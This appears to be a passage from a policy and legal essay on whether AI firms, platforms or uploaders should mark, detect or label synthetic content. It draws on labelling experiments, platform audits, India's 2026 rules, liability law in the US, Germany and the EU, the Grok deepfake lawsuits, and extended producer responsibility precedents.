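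Labelling some AI content can also make unlabelled fakes seem more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six, chosen at random. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, while unlabelled images gained about a fifth of that amount. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, in two experiments with 11,044 participants. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, so it may be stronger for pictures. The Debrief reports an experiment with over 400 people in which disclosing AI involvement made science misinformation more credible. The larger studies suggest that labels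 make falsehoods less credible, so that finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The need to know whether AI produced something therefore seems strongest for people who care about origin itself, such as teachers and moderators, and weaker for those who use origin to judge whether something is true. The need may also be growing fastest for text, where marking works least well. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, in which people became harder to fool with AI images over time but easier to fool with AI text.

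### Certifying genuine content instead

Proponents argue that detection needs the developer's help because, if an outsider finds a difference between real and generated content, a developer can train the next generator to remove it. A watermark avoids this problem because the developer puts the difference there on purpose. In 2024 Knott and colleagues acknowledged that some outside detectors already worked impressively on images from particular generators, so the claim is mainly about whether outside detectors will keep working as developers train new generators.

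Platforms where AI outputs appear agree that they need help detecting them. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) collects case studies for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. TikTok reported that its detection and labelling would benefit greatly if model builders added more provenance data or watermarks. The dating app Bumble, which looks for fake profiles, thought a shared provenance standard would solve its detection problems if the whole industry adopted it.

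A rival plan does not depend on the generating firm. A camera could sign each photograph as it takes it, and editing software and publishers could preserve the signature, so that viewers could recognise genuine pictures instead of having to detect fakes. The C2PA format already supports this, and YouTube displays a "captured with a camera" notice when the metadata confirms it. One advantage is that honest photographers want to keep the signature, whereas someone spreading a fake wants to remove the mark identifying it as AI-generated. The plan also works against open-weight models, whose users can switch marking off.

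Its weakness is the long transition before most cameras sign their images. In the earlier example of a million images, 200,000 were synthetic and 800,000 were not. If cameras had signed 10% of the genuine ones, about 22% of the unsigned images would be synthetic, compared with 20% of the whole collection, so a missing signature would be almost no evidence that an image was synthetic. If cameras had signed 90%, about 71% of the unsigned images would be synthetic, but someone who filmed a real event with an old phone would then face unfair suspicion. Signatures are useful much sooner as evidence that an image is genuine, since a newspaper can rely on a signed photograph even if few other cameras sign theirs.

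Certification cannot replace detection for text, because no device can confirm that a person composed the words typed into it. It also doesn't stop anyone from putting a false caption on a real photograph, and labels made such posts more believable in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. They still recommend exploring certification, because their participants were more inclined to reject true claims than to accept false ones, and warning labels do not correct that. Knott and colleagues want both certification and detection, with separate laws for each. That seems right for photographs and video, but the generating firm's help is still hard to replace for essays and product reviews.

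### Cost and competition

Knott and his co-authors argue that the cost is bearable because small companies could build on open-source detectors, governments could help to pay, and a free detector could carry advertising. They give no estimate in money, and computing may not be the main cost. In 2024 they cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had possessed a text detector for two years without releasing it. The tool was reportedly "99.9% effective" on long enough texts, though they give no false positive rate. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text were detectable and a rival's were not.

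If the report is accurate, it supports the view that firms will not act unprompted, and it explains why. A firm that alone makes its text detectable may lose customers to one that does not. If the law imposes the same rule on every firm, customers can't avoid detection by switching firms, and most of that cost disappears. The duty can therefore be affordable when every firm has it, even if it is expensive for the first firm to volunteer. This depends heavily on which models the rule covers, because users who dislike detection could still move to an open-weight model. Knott and colleagues propose to prevent this by stopping the release of frontier weights. Anyone who accepts their solution has to count the loss of those models among its disadvantages.

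Firms do have one selfish reason to build detectors. A model that trains indiscriminately on AI output gets worse, a problem known as model collapse, so developers want to keep such material out of their training data. But a private detector is enough for that. Voluntary practice can also lapse. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages while it studied, among other things, how well classifiers could recognise the model's text. Knott and colleagues treat this as a precedent for their rule, and note that OpenAI did not repeat the process for GPT-3 and its successors.

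### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a way to decide who should carry a burden like this one. He argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if another party is more to blame. Calabresi was writing mainly about who should pay after an accident, which leaves that party free to choose its own precautions. A duty to mark or detect AI outputs prescribes the precaution, so lawmakers have to know more in advance.

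If the harm to be prevented is someone taking a synthetic picture for a real one, the person who posted it could have prevented it with almost no effort by adding the word "AI". Disclosure is therefore a sensible duty for honest users and professional deployers. But a deceiver will not comply, and the law often can't force them to because they are anonymous or in another country.

Viewers are also poorly placed to check a picture's origin, because each of them would have to repeat the same work. If a million people each spend 30 seconds checking a picture, that takes more than 8,000 hours in total, whereas a platform could check it once and show everyone the result. But the platform has to guess where the picture came from unless the generating firm has marked it, and the firm can't control whether anyone reads the mark.

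A calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that synthetic pictures would do 100 units of harm if nobody took precautions.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Generating firms mark, platforms ignore the marks | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Platforms use forensic detection, without marks | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Generating firms mark, platforms read the marks and add labels | 10 | 40 | 50 |

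The generating firm can mark outputs at the lowest cost, and the platform can read the marks and label the content at the lowest cost, but neither step achieves much alone. It is therefore a mistake to look for a single cheapest cost avoider, and the law does better to assign each party its own step.

The result depends on what share of the harm comes from firms that would comply. If it were only a fifth, marking and reading together would prevent 12 units of harm instead of 60, and the total would be 98, worse than forensic detection without marks. The size of that share is the main empirical question dividing supporters and opponents of a duty to mark. Supporters expect most deceivers to use whatever popular tool is at hand, while opponents expect the harmful ones to seek out models without marks.

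Leibowicz and Cardona describe a dispute over whether companies that build generative tools should moderate content before it reaches a platform. Some people object that this would stifle expression and give a few companies too much control. That objection applies to a firm that refuses requests or tracks its customers' work across the web, but much less to one that marks every output without judging it.

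### Relying on platforms

The news site Indicator tested whether platforms label AI content when the decision is theirs. Over three weeks, before the EU's marking rule took effect, its journalists published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos.

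Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Each company was both the generating firm and the platform, with every technical advantage that the argument for the generating firm relies on, so these failures count against simply assigning the duty to either one. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. Some of the failures may therefore be decisions not to display a label, which better watermarking would not fix.

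Every post in the audit contained AI content, so it measured missed labels but not how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs. The posts were also not a random sample of what circulates. But other evidence also suggests that voluntary practice is uneven. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms in 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI content.

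Combining the audit with the German experiment gives a rough idea of what partial labelling achieves. If a label makes a fake seem 0.27 standard deviations less authentic, and each unlabelled fake seems more authentic by a fifth of that amount, then labelling 33% of fakes makes the average fake seem only about 0.05 standard deviations less authentic. That is a fifth of the effect of labelling them all. If platforms labelled fewer than about one in six, fakes would seem more authentic on average than with no labels. The spillover probably varies with the share labelled, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a labelling scheme with low coverage can be close to useless.

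### India's allocation

India has made large social media platforms responsible for checking whether uploads are synthetic. Its Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026, which took effect on 20 February, cover realistic synthetic images, audio and video, but not plain text. A platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic and use suitable technical measures to verify the answer. If the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it prominently. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, risks losing its legal protection against liability for what its users post.

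Services that generate such content must also label it and, where technically feasible, attach permanent metadata with an identifier. But the rules do not require them to give the public a detector.

This arrangement fits part of the cost argument well. The uploader knows whether the content is synthetic and declares it. The platform checks the declaration, and it sees every upload, including pictures from models that people run at home. China also has its platforms check uploads. Verification is difficult when the uploader lies and the mark is missing, because the platform then has to rely on forensic detection. If it received ten million genuine uploads a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly label 100,000 of them. The platform risks losing its legal protection if it misses synthetic content, so it has a reason to label too much. The experiments suggest that people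 would believe genuine uploads less once they were labelled.

India's rules thus make the platform's success depend on help from generating firms, but they require less of those firms than Knott and his co-authors would. Requiring firms to supply platforms with detectors would reduce the guesswork, at little extra cost to firms that already mark their outputs. A similar audit in India could show whether the rules have raised labelling above the third that Indicator found.

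### Profit and blame

Many people would place the duty on generating firms for a moral reason unrelated to cost. The firms earn money from a product that makes deception easier, so they should pay to manage the risk. The usual reply is that the firm deceives nobody. The woman who posted the flooded station chose to mislead people, and the firm is no more responsible for that than a pen manufacturer is for forged letters.

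The reply is right about blame but does not settle who should take precautions. More than one party can have a duty concerning the same harm. A bank has to guard against fraud, and that does not make the fraudster any less guilty. The comparison with pens also leaves out scale and control. A pen does not let one person produce thousands of convincing letters in an afternoon, and its maker, unlike a firm that runs its own image generator, has no practical way to mark what people produce with it.

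The argument from profit, however, does not single out the generating firm, because the app company also earns a subscription fee and the platform sells advertising next to the picture. It also barely applies to a developer that gives its model away, although that model may create more risk than a commercial one. And Knott and colleagues suggest that governments might pay some of the compliance costs, especially for small companies, but taxpayers would then be covering a risk that someone else profits from.

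Profit helps to justify making the generating firm pay for a precaution, but the firm could pay without carrying it out. If profit were the only consideration, a levy on generating firms and platforms could fund a public detection service that neither would have to run. The reason to make the generating firm do the marking itself is that nobody else can do it as well.

The reported OpenAI survey somewhat strengthens the moral case, because it suggests that part of a firm's income may depend on its text being hard to detect. A firm that withholds a working detector to keep that income is doing more than selling a neutral tool. But it would be unfair to assume that the 30% of users were all planning to deceive someone. Some may write in a second language, or fear that readers will dismiss accurate work if they learn AI helped with it. The headline experiments support that fear. Marking every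 output burdens these users too, so the case for the duty is stronger when detectors are used to answer specific questions about origin than when every mark automatically becomes a public warning.

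## What liability law already demands of a firm after release

A legislature can require firms to mark their outputs or supply a detector. A court could achieve a similar result without a new statute by holding that a firm that did neither was careless or sold a defective product, and must compensate someone who was harmed. No court appears to have done so yet, and such a claim would face obstacles.

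A fraudster phones a pensioner using a clone of her grandson's voice. He cries and says he needs $20,000 for a lawyer, and she transfers the money. He made the clone on a commercial website from a few seconds of the grandson's holiday video. The firm that runs the website didn't watermark the audio or offer a detector. The fraudster is liable, but the police can't find him, so she sues the firm.

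### Negligence and the fraudster in between

Negligence is the general rule that people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In common-law countries such as the US and England, the pensioner must prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

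The firm will argue that it owed the victim no duty because she was never its customer and a criminal deliberately misused its service. American courts are often receptive to this argument. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), a man sued banks that had issued credit cards to an impostor using his name. The South Carolina Supreme Court rejected the claim because the banks' relationship with potential victims of identity theft was too remote. But many courts will still hold a firm liable for harm caused by a third party's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the firm's conduct careless.

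A recent fraud case was more favourable to victims. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes *Bouck v. Meta*, in which people who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks blamed Facebook advertisements and alleged that Meta's own AI tool had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let their negligence claim proceed. He held that they did not need a "special relationship" with Meta because they alleged that it had done more than stand by while fraudsters used its platforms. A firm also does more than stand by when its tool synthesises the grandson's voice for a fraudster.

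A well-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that frauds using the firm's voices cost victims $20 million a year, and that a watermark and detector would prevent 4% of this, or $800,000. If they cost $500,000 a year to run, the firm would be careless not to provide them.

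A firm that had tried to detect its own outputs would have a stronger defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a case over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company's extensive efforts to reduce errors showed that it was not negligent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A voice firm with a reasonable detector could make the same argument, even if the detector missed this call.

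Another difficulty is that the pensioner lost money without suffering any injury or damage to her property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and American and English courts usually refuse to compensate it in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship, such as adviser and client. One reason is that financial losses can spread to many people. A fraud claim would avoid the rule, but she would then have to show that the firm knowingly helped the fraudster.

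### Whether a detector would have prevented the loss

The pensioner must also show that she would probably have kept her money if the firm had offered a detector. She heard the voice over the phone, so she had no file to upload. Suppose there was a 10% chance that anyone would have checked the call as it happened, an 80% chance that the detector would have recognised the voice over a phone line, and a 50% chance that she would have believed the warning in time. The detector would then have had a 4% chance of saving her money, whereas civil courts generally require a chance of more than 50%.

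The same 4% was enough to show that the firm was careless, because across all victims the detector would have prevented more harm than it cost. But no victim can prove that the detector would have saved her. Negligence law therefore gives the firm little reason to adopt a cheap precaution that prevents a small share of a large harm. A statute can require the precaution without anyone having to identify the people it would protect.

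If telephone companies checked every call automatically, with the same 80% detection rate and a 70% chance that she would heed a warning, the probability would be 56%, and she might win. But telephone companies can't check for the firm's voices until the firm gives them a detector, so the firm's failure to supply one helps keep the evidence of causation weak.

She also has to prove that this firm made the voice, which is hard if the audio carries no mark. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she could not identify which company had made it. Each maker could be held liable in proportion to its market share. Courts have rarely extended that approach to other products. A firm that marks its audio is therefore easier to sue, so liability can reward a firm for being unable to recognise its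 own outputs.

### Design defects, and what counts as a product

The pensioner could also bring a product liability claim. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Her lawyer could propose the same voice service with a watermark and a detector as the alternative. Watermarking methods for audio already exist, but the lawyer would need evidence that one works on telephone calls without degrading the sound too much. Courts in some states instead ask whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer expects, although the pensioner was not a consumer of this product.

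A court first has to decide what the "product" is. The recording is a poor candidate, judging by *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's ideas and expression as a product. A court may be more willing to treat the system that generates the recording as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from the ideas expressed in it. The Center for Humane Technology, which supported the mother, reports that the court denied almost all of the defendants' motions to dismiss.

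The pensioner's best argument is therefore that the service lacks a safety feature, as a saw might lack a guard. If the firm had built a watermark and a software fault had left it out of this recording, she could also allege a manufacturing defect, meaning that the item differed from its intended design. But US product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the defective product, so it does not solve the problem of pure economic loss.

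### Duties that continue after release

Manufacturers sometimes have to act on dangers that emerge after a product is in use. Section 10 of the *Restatement* describes an American duty to warn after sale, which many states recognise in some form. It applies if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which requires that:

1. the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property;
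2. the seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk;
3. the seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The voice firm may well know about fraud from complaints and news reports. It can identify its customers, including the fraudster, but not the people he will call. It could warn banks and telephone companies, though they probably already know that voice cloning exists. Telling them how to recognise this firm's voices would be more useful, but that comes close to supplying a detector, which Section 10 does not clearly require. The section also does not generally require sellers to monitor their products in use, since the *Restatement* considers constant monitoring too burdensome for most products, with prescription drugs as the main exception.

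German law requires more. Its courts have derived a duty to monitor one's product in use (*Produktbeobachtungspflicht*) from the general rule on wrongful harm in section 823(1) of the Civil Code. The duty begins when the product is released, even if the manufacturer knows of no danger. The manufacturer must collect complaints and actively look for accident reports and new research. In a 1986 case about a motorcycle that became unstable when fitted with another company's fairing, the Federal Court of Justice held that the duty can extend to dangerous combinations with other firms' accessories. If the manufacturer discovers a danger, it must respond, often with a warning and sometimes with more.

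This duty would require the firm behind the voice service to follow reports of fraud and reconsider its safeguards. Monitoring how criminals use a system is much less demanding than searching the internet for each of its outputs. A motorcycle manufacturer has to learn that a fairing is dangerous, but it does not have to locate every motorcycle fitted with one. A court might still decide that a firm with evidence of widespread fraud should have added a watermark.

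Section 823(1) protects life, health, property and certain other rights, but not money as such. The pensioner therefore has the same difficulty in Germany as in the US. Her grandson may have a better claim, because German courts protect a general right of personality, which can include control over one's own voice. It is less clear whether the duty to observe products also protects that right.

### What the EU's revised directive compensates

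The EU has revised its rules on strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The new directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Earlier products generally stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A major change to an older system may bring it under the new rules.

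The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) settles that software is a product, including an AI system that customers use over the internet, and that the AI system's provider counts as a manufacturer. But information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files. The directive therefore covers the service that made the cloned recording but not the recording itself. Open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

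The directive also treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Most AI services run on the firm's own servers, so a firm can't easily argue that it lost control at release. If a voice service becomes unsafe because its safeguards are out of date, the directive can hold the firm responsible. When a defect and a third party's actions both cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, which weakens the defence that a criminal misused the product.

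These rules would help the pensioner considerably if they covered her loss, but their list of compensable damage is short, and the text excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as grounds of liability on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

| Consequence of the cloned call | Does the directive cover it? |
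|---|---|
| The pensioner's $20,000 | No, this is pure economic loss |
| Treatment for depression that a doctor certifies | Yes, if a defect in the service caused it |
| Being deceived, without further harm | No |
| Her grandson's loss of control over his voice | No, a privacy infringement is not enough by itself |
| Damage to his reputation | No, reputation is not among the listed kinds of damage |

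Compensation for psychological injury covers financial losses that result from the injury, such as the cost of therapy. The theft of her savings caused the injury rather than resulting from it, so she still could not recover the money this way. People most often expect detection to prevent deception, lost reputation and lost money, and the directive leaves all three to other law.

National courts can still award compensation for these harms under national rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules.

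### Section 230 and who created the content

American firms may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not Meta.

Immunity under Section 230 depends on who provided the content. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains. A firm whose own system generated the content seems to fit that description, which would leave it without immunity. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't cover AI companies, according to Reason. Daily Journal's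 *Defamation by chatbot* reaches the same conclusion from a ruling against the website Roommates.com, which lost its protection because it had materially contributed to unlawful content.

In *The Pipe Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring argues for wider immunity. It relies on cases in which courts protected features that treat all content alike, such as recommendations and notifications. On this view, an AI model is a neutral tool, and the unlawful element comes from the user's prompt.

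Two decisions by the same judge on the same day suggest when Section 230 protects a firm. In *Bouck*, he refused Meta immunity because its AI had allegedly generated some of the false statements in the advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved a similar investment fraud, he dismissed the case because the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The pensioner's case lies between them, because the fraudster wrote the words but the firm supplied the voice that made her believe them. *Bouck* seems the closer comparison, since the deception was an impersonation.

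The judge dismissed the *Bouck* victims' claims anyway in June 2026, because a federal statute bars certain state-law claims about false statements in connection with securities. A different judge dismissed two similar cases in July. That statute would not affect the pensioner, who bought no securities, but all she could take from *Bouck* is an early ruling on unproven allegations. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to grant immunity at this stage of generative AI cases.

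### The Grok cases

The largest group of lawsuits about generated images concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Users of the social network X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026. Her claims include negligence and defective design, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

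An anonymous woman filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in California the same month, accusing xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and still leaving out safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). A judge later refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over images of them as minors. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (2026) says their case could test the limits of Section 230.

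More suits followed in November. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok posted sexualised images of her under her own photograph, some with her hijab removed. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint. Virginia and Oregon then became the first US states to sue over such images, as Stanciuc reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). They allege that the company misled the public about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without proper safeguards.

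These claims mostly concern which requests Grok fulfilled. A watermark would have done little to help the victims, because the images often appeared publicly as Grok's replies and were humiliating whether or not anyone thought they were real. A win for the victims would therefore support a duty to refuse certain requests more than a duty to mark or detect outputs.

The states' allegation about misleading safety claims could matter more for detection. If a firm falsely advertised that it watermarks every output, a state could sue on similar grounds. The wording of the promise would be important. In *Bouck*, the judge found that Meta's terms of service expressed only an aspiration to combat fraud and did not bind it to do anything.

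In London, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images and video of her, relying on data protection law and misuse of private information. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company says it has removed images that broke its rules, and that the rest cannot infringe her privacy because reasonable people would recognise them as AI-generated fiction. The company also says it did not determine what users wrote in their prompts. Asato replies that it rewrote those prompts to add graphic details and published the results from its own account.

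If the court accepts the argument about obvious fiction, a visible AI label could become a partial defence, which would give firms a reason to label their outputs. But the label would protect the firm better than the victim, since a labelled sexual image can still humiliate her.

In July the company also sued a user, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company blames deliberate misuse while others are suing it for making such misuse possible. Both could be right, since a user can be guilty even if the safeguards were inadequate.

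Minnesota has banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the law on free-speech grounds. In September a federal judge let the state enforce it while the case continues, as MPR News reports in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling does little to settle the free-speech question. xAI has appealed.

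Cases about audio and text have also relied on existing rights. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal court in New York let two voice actors pursue state-law claims against a firm they accused of selling clones of their voices. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge relied on ordinary precedents in letting the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations by its chatbot. Neither case concerns a listener who mistook a clone for a real person.

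### Criminal liability in Germany

Individuals at a generative AI firm can be criminally liable under German law, but only for much worse conduct than failing to supply a detector. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Public prosecutors and legal scholars analysed hypothetical cases separately, then resolved their differences.

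They concluded that the user is normally the main offender. A company cannot commit a crime under German law, but the person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence. That person must have acted with intent, which can include foreseeing the abuse and accepting it, but not mere carelessness. State-of-the-art safeguards make a finding of intent unlikely, but they must be in place whenever a user gets access, which means at download for a downloadable model and at every request for an online service. Banning abuse in the terms of use does not protect against liability, and may even help to prove that the firm foresaw the abuse.

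The person responsible for storing illegal images is not liable until they learn of the images, and must then act without delay. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal proceedings against a provider. Their closest precedent is from 1998, when a Munich court convicted the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary because users could reach abuse images through its internet service. A higher court later overturned the conviction.

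The analysis covers only abuse images, but aiding fraud also requires intent in Germany. The managers of an ordinary voice-cloning service would therefore be hard to convict merely for not watermarking its output. Convicting them could be easier if they knew that a particular customer was defrauding people and kept serving him.

### When a firm breaks a marking law

Suppose a statute required the voice firm to watermark its audio and the firm did not. In most American states, breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness if the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the claimant. This is called negligence per se. In California, the violation creates a presumption of carelessness, which the firm can try to rebut. The pensioner would no longer need to argue about what a reasonable firm would do, but she would still have to prove causation and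 a compensable loss.

German law could offer her more. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code lets people claim damages if they are harmed by a breach of a statute that protects individuals, and this can include purely financial losses. The EU's AI Act does not itself give victims a claim for damages over unmarked content, but its preamble lists fraud and impersonation among the dangers that justify the marking rule in Article 50. A German court could take this as evidence that the rule protects people like the pensioner, but the courts have not settled whether it does or whether it protects only public trust in information.

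The revised Product Liability Directive similarly presumes that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Whether marking is a *safety* requirement is debatable, and the presumption would not make the directive cover stolen money.

Breach of a marking statute can therefore establish part of a claim, perhaps the most difficult part in Germany, but it doesn't prove that a mark would have changed the outcome. The pensioner would probably still lose her case, because there was only a 4% chance that a watermark and detector would have saved her money.

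## Older duties on manufacturers to mark, trace or take back their products

Liability law applies after someone has suffered harm. Legislatures have also given manufacturers duties that apply whether or not a product hurts anyone, such as paying to recycle old fridges or printing a serial number on every box of pills. Some of these duties resemble a duty to mark AI outputs or make them detectable, and several have been in force long enough to have results.

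### Paying for a product after its sale

Product stewardship is the idea that everyone who makes, sells or uses a product shares responsibility for its effects over its whole life. Its legal form, extended producer responsibility, makes the producer pay for or organise what happens to the product after use. Swedish researcher Thomas Lindhqvist introduced the concept in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry, according to ILSR's *The Concepts of Extended Producer Responsibility and Product Stewardship* (1993). His definition, quoted in the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Extended Producer Responsibility*, makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's "entire life cycle", especially for take-back, recycling and final disposal.

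Until then, municipalities had usually collected the waste and residents had paid for it. When producers pay instead, the cost becomes part of the product's price. Lindhqvist's *Extended Producer Responsibility*, a set of slides looking back on the policy, lists its aims as more separate collection, more and better recycling, and better product design. Sweden now applies the policy to seven groups of products, including batteries, tyres and pharmaceuticals, according to the Swedish EPA's *Extended Producer Responsibility in Sweden* (2020).

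Under the EU's directive on electronic waste, a company that sells kettles must register in each country where it sells them, report the weight sold, and print a crossed-out bin on each kettle to tell people not to throw it in the household rubbish. The owner eventually takes the kettle to a municipal site, or to a shop, which must accept it free of charge when selling a replacement. A contractor then dismantles it at the producer's expense, but the producer doesn't have to find it.

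Producers can do this individually or join a collective scheme, typically a not-for-profit body that hires the contractors and divides the cost among its members. Collective schemes are cheaper to run because nobody has to sort products by brand, but they weaken the incentive to design better products. Suppose a company with 10% of the market could spend €200,000 a year on a design that saves recyclers €1 million. If it paid only for its own products, it would gain €800,000. If the scheme split all costs by market share, the company would receive only a tenth of the saving, €100,000, and lose money on the redesign. For this reason, Lindhqvist wanted each manufacturer to be responsible for its own products. Some schemes now try to restore the incentive by charging lower fees for products that are easier to repair or recycle.

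EuRIC's *WEEE Directive Evaluation* (2025), a recycling association's summary of the European Commission's review, reports that the EU collected 4.9 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2021, slightly less than 50% of the weight of equipment sold, against a target of 65%. Only Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia met the target, according to Interreg Central Europe's *EU Commission Evaluates WEEE Directive* (2025).

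Whether appliance collection has improved depends on whether it is compared with sales or with waste. Between 2012 and 2021, the weight collected grew by 68% and the weight sold by 80%, so collection fell slightly relative to sales. But waste grew by only 20%, because people keep appliances for years, so the share of waste collected rose considerably. A detection scheme would have a similar problem, because it could report the share of its members' outputs that it recognises or the share of all synthetic content, and the two figures could differ widely.

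Producers pay for collection, but the directive makes governments responsible for reaching the target. FEAD (2026), the European waste management association, has asked the Commission to clarify and strengthen producers' responsibility for meeting the target. The Commission has until 31 December 2026 to assess whether the directive needs revising (WEEE Forum, *Towards more meaningful and robust WEEE management targets*, 2025).

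Free-riding is a persistent problem. A seller abroad can ship kettles to customers through an online marketplace without registering. The kettles end up in the same collection points, and registered producers pay for them. If unregistered sellers supplied 10% of all kettles, the others would each pay about 11% more than their fair share. A joint position by environmental groups, published by EEB (2026), treats free-riding through online platforms as a separate issue in the revision. Since July 2023, Germany has made marketplaces partly responsible by forbidding them to offer electrical goods from unregistered producers.

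The directive also provides for producers that go out of business. A producer must give a financial guarantee when it puts a product on the market, for example by joining a collective scheme, taking out recycling insurance or paying into a blocked bank account. For products sold before August 2005, the companies still in the market share the cost.

Waste schemes are a precedent for making producers pay, but they have little to do with recognising a product that someone wants to disguise. Duties to mark products are a closer precedent for that. How far they apply to synthetic content depends on four facts: anyone can copy a picture for free, the mark may not survive, people can easily avoid the mark by using an open-weight model, and the people who need to check the picture are usually not the firm that made it.

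### Plastic explosives

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a plastic explosive, in a radio cassette player. Plastic explosives give off almost no vapour, so the detectors of the time often missed them.

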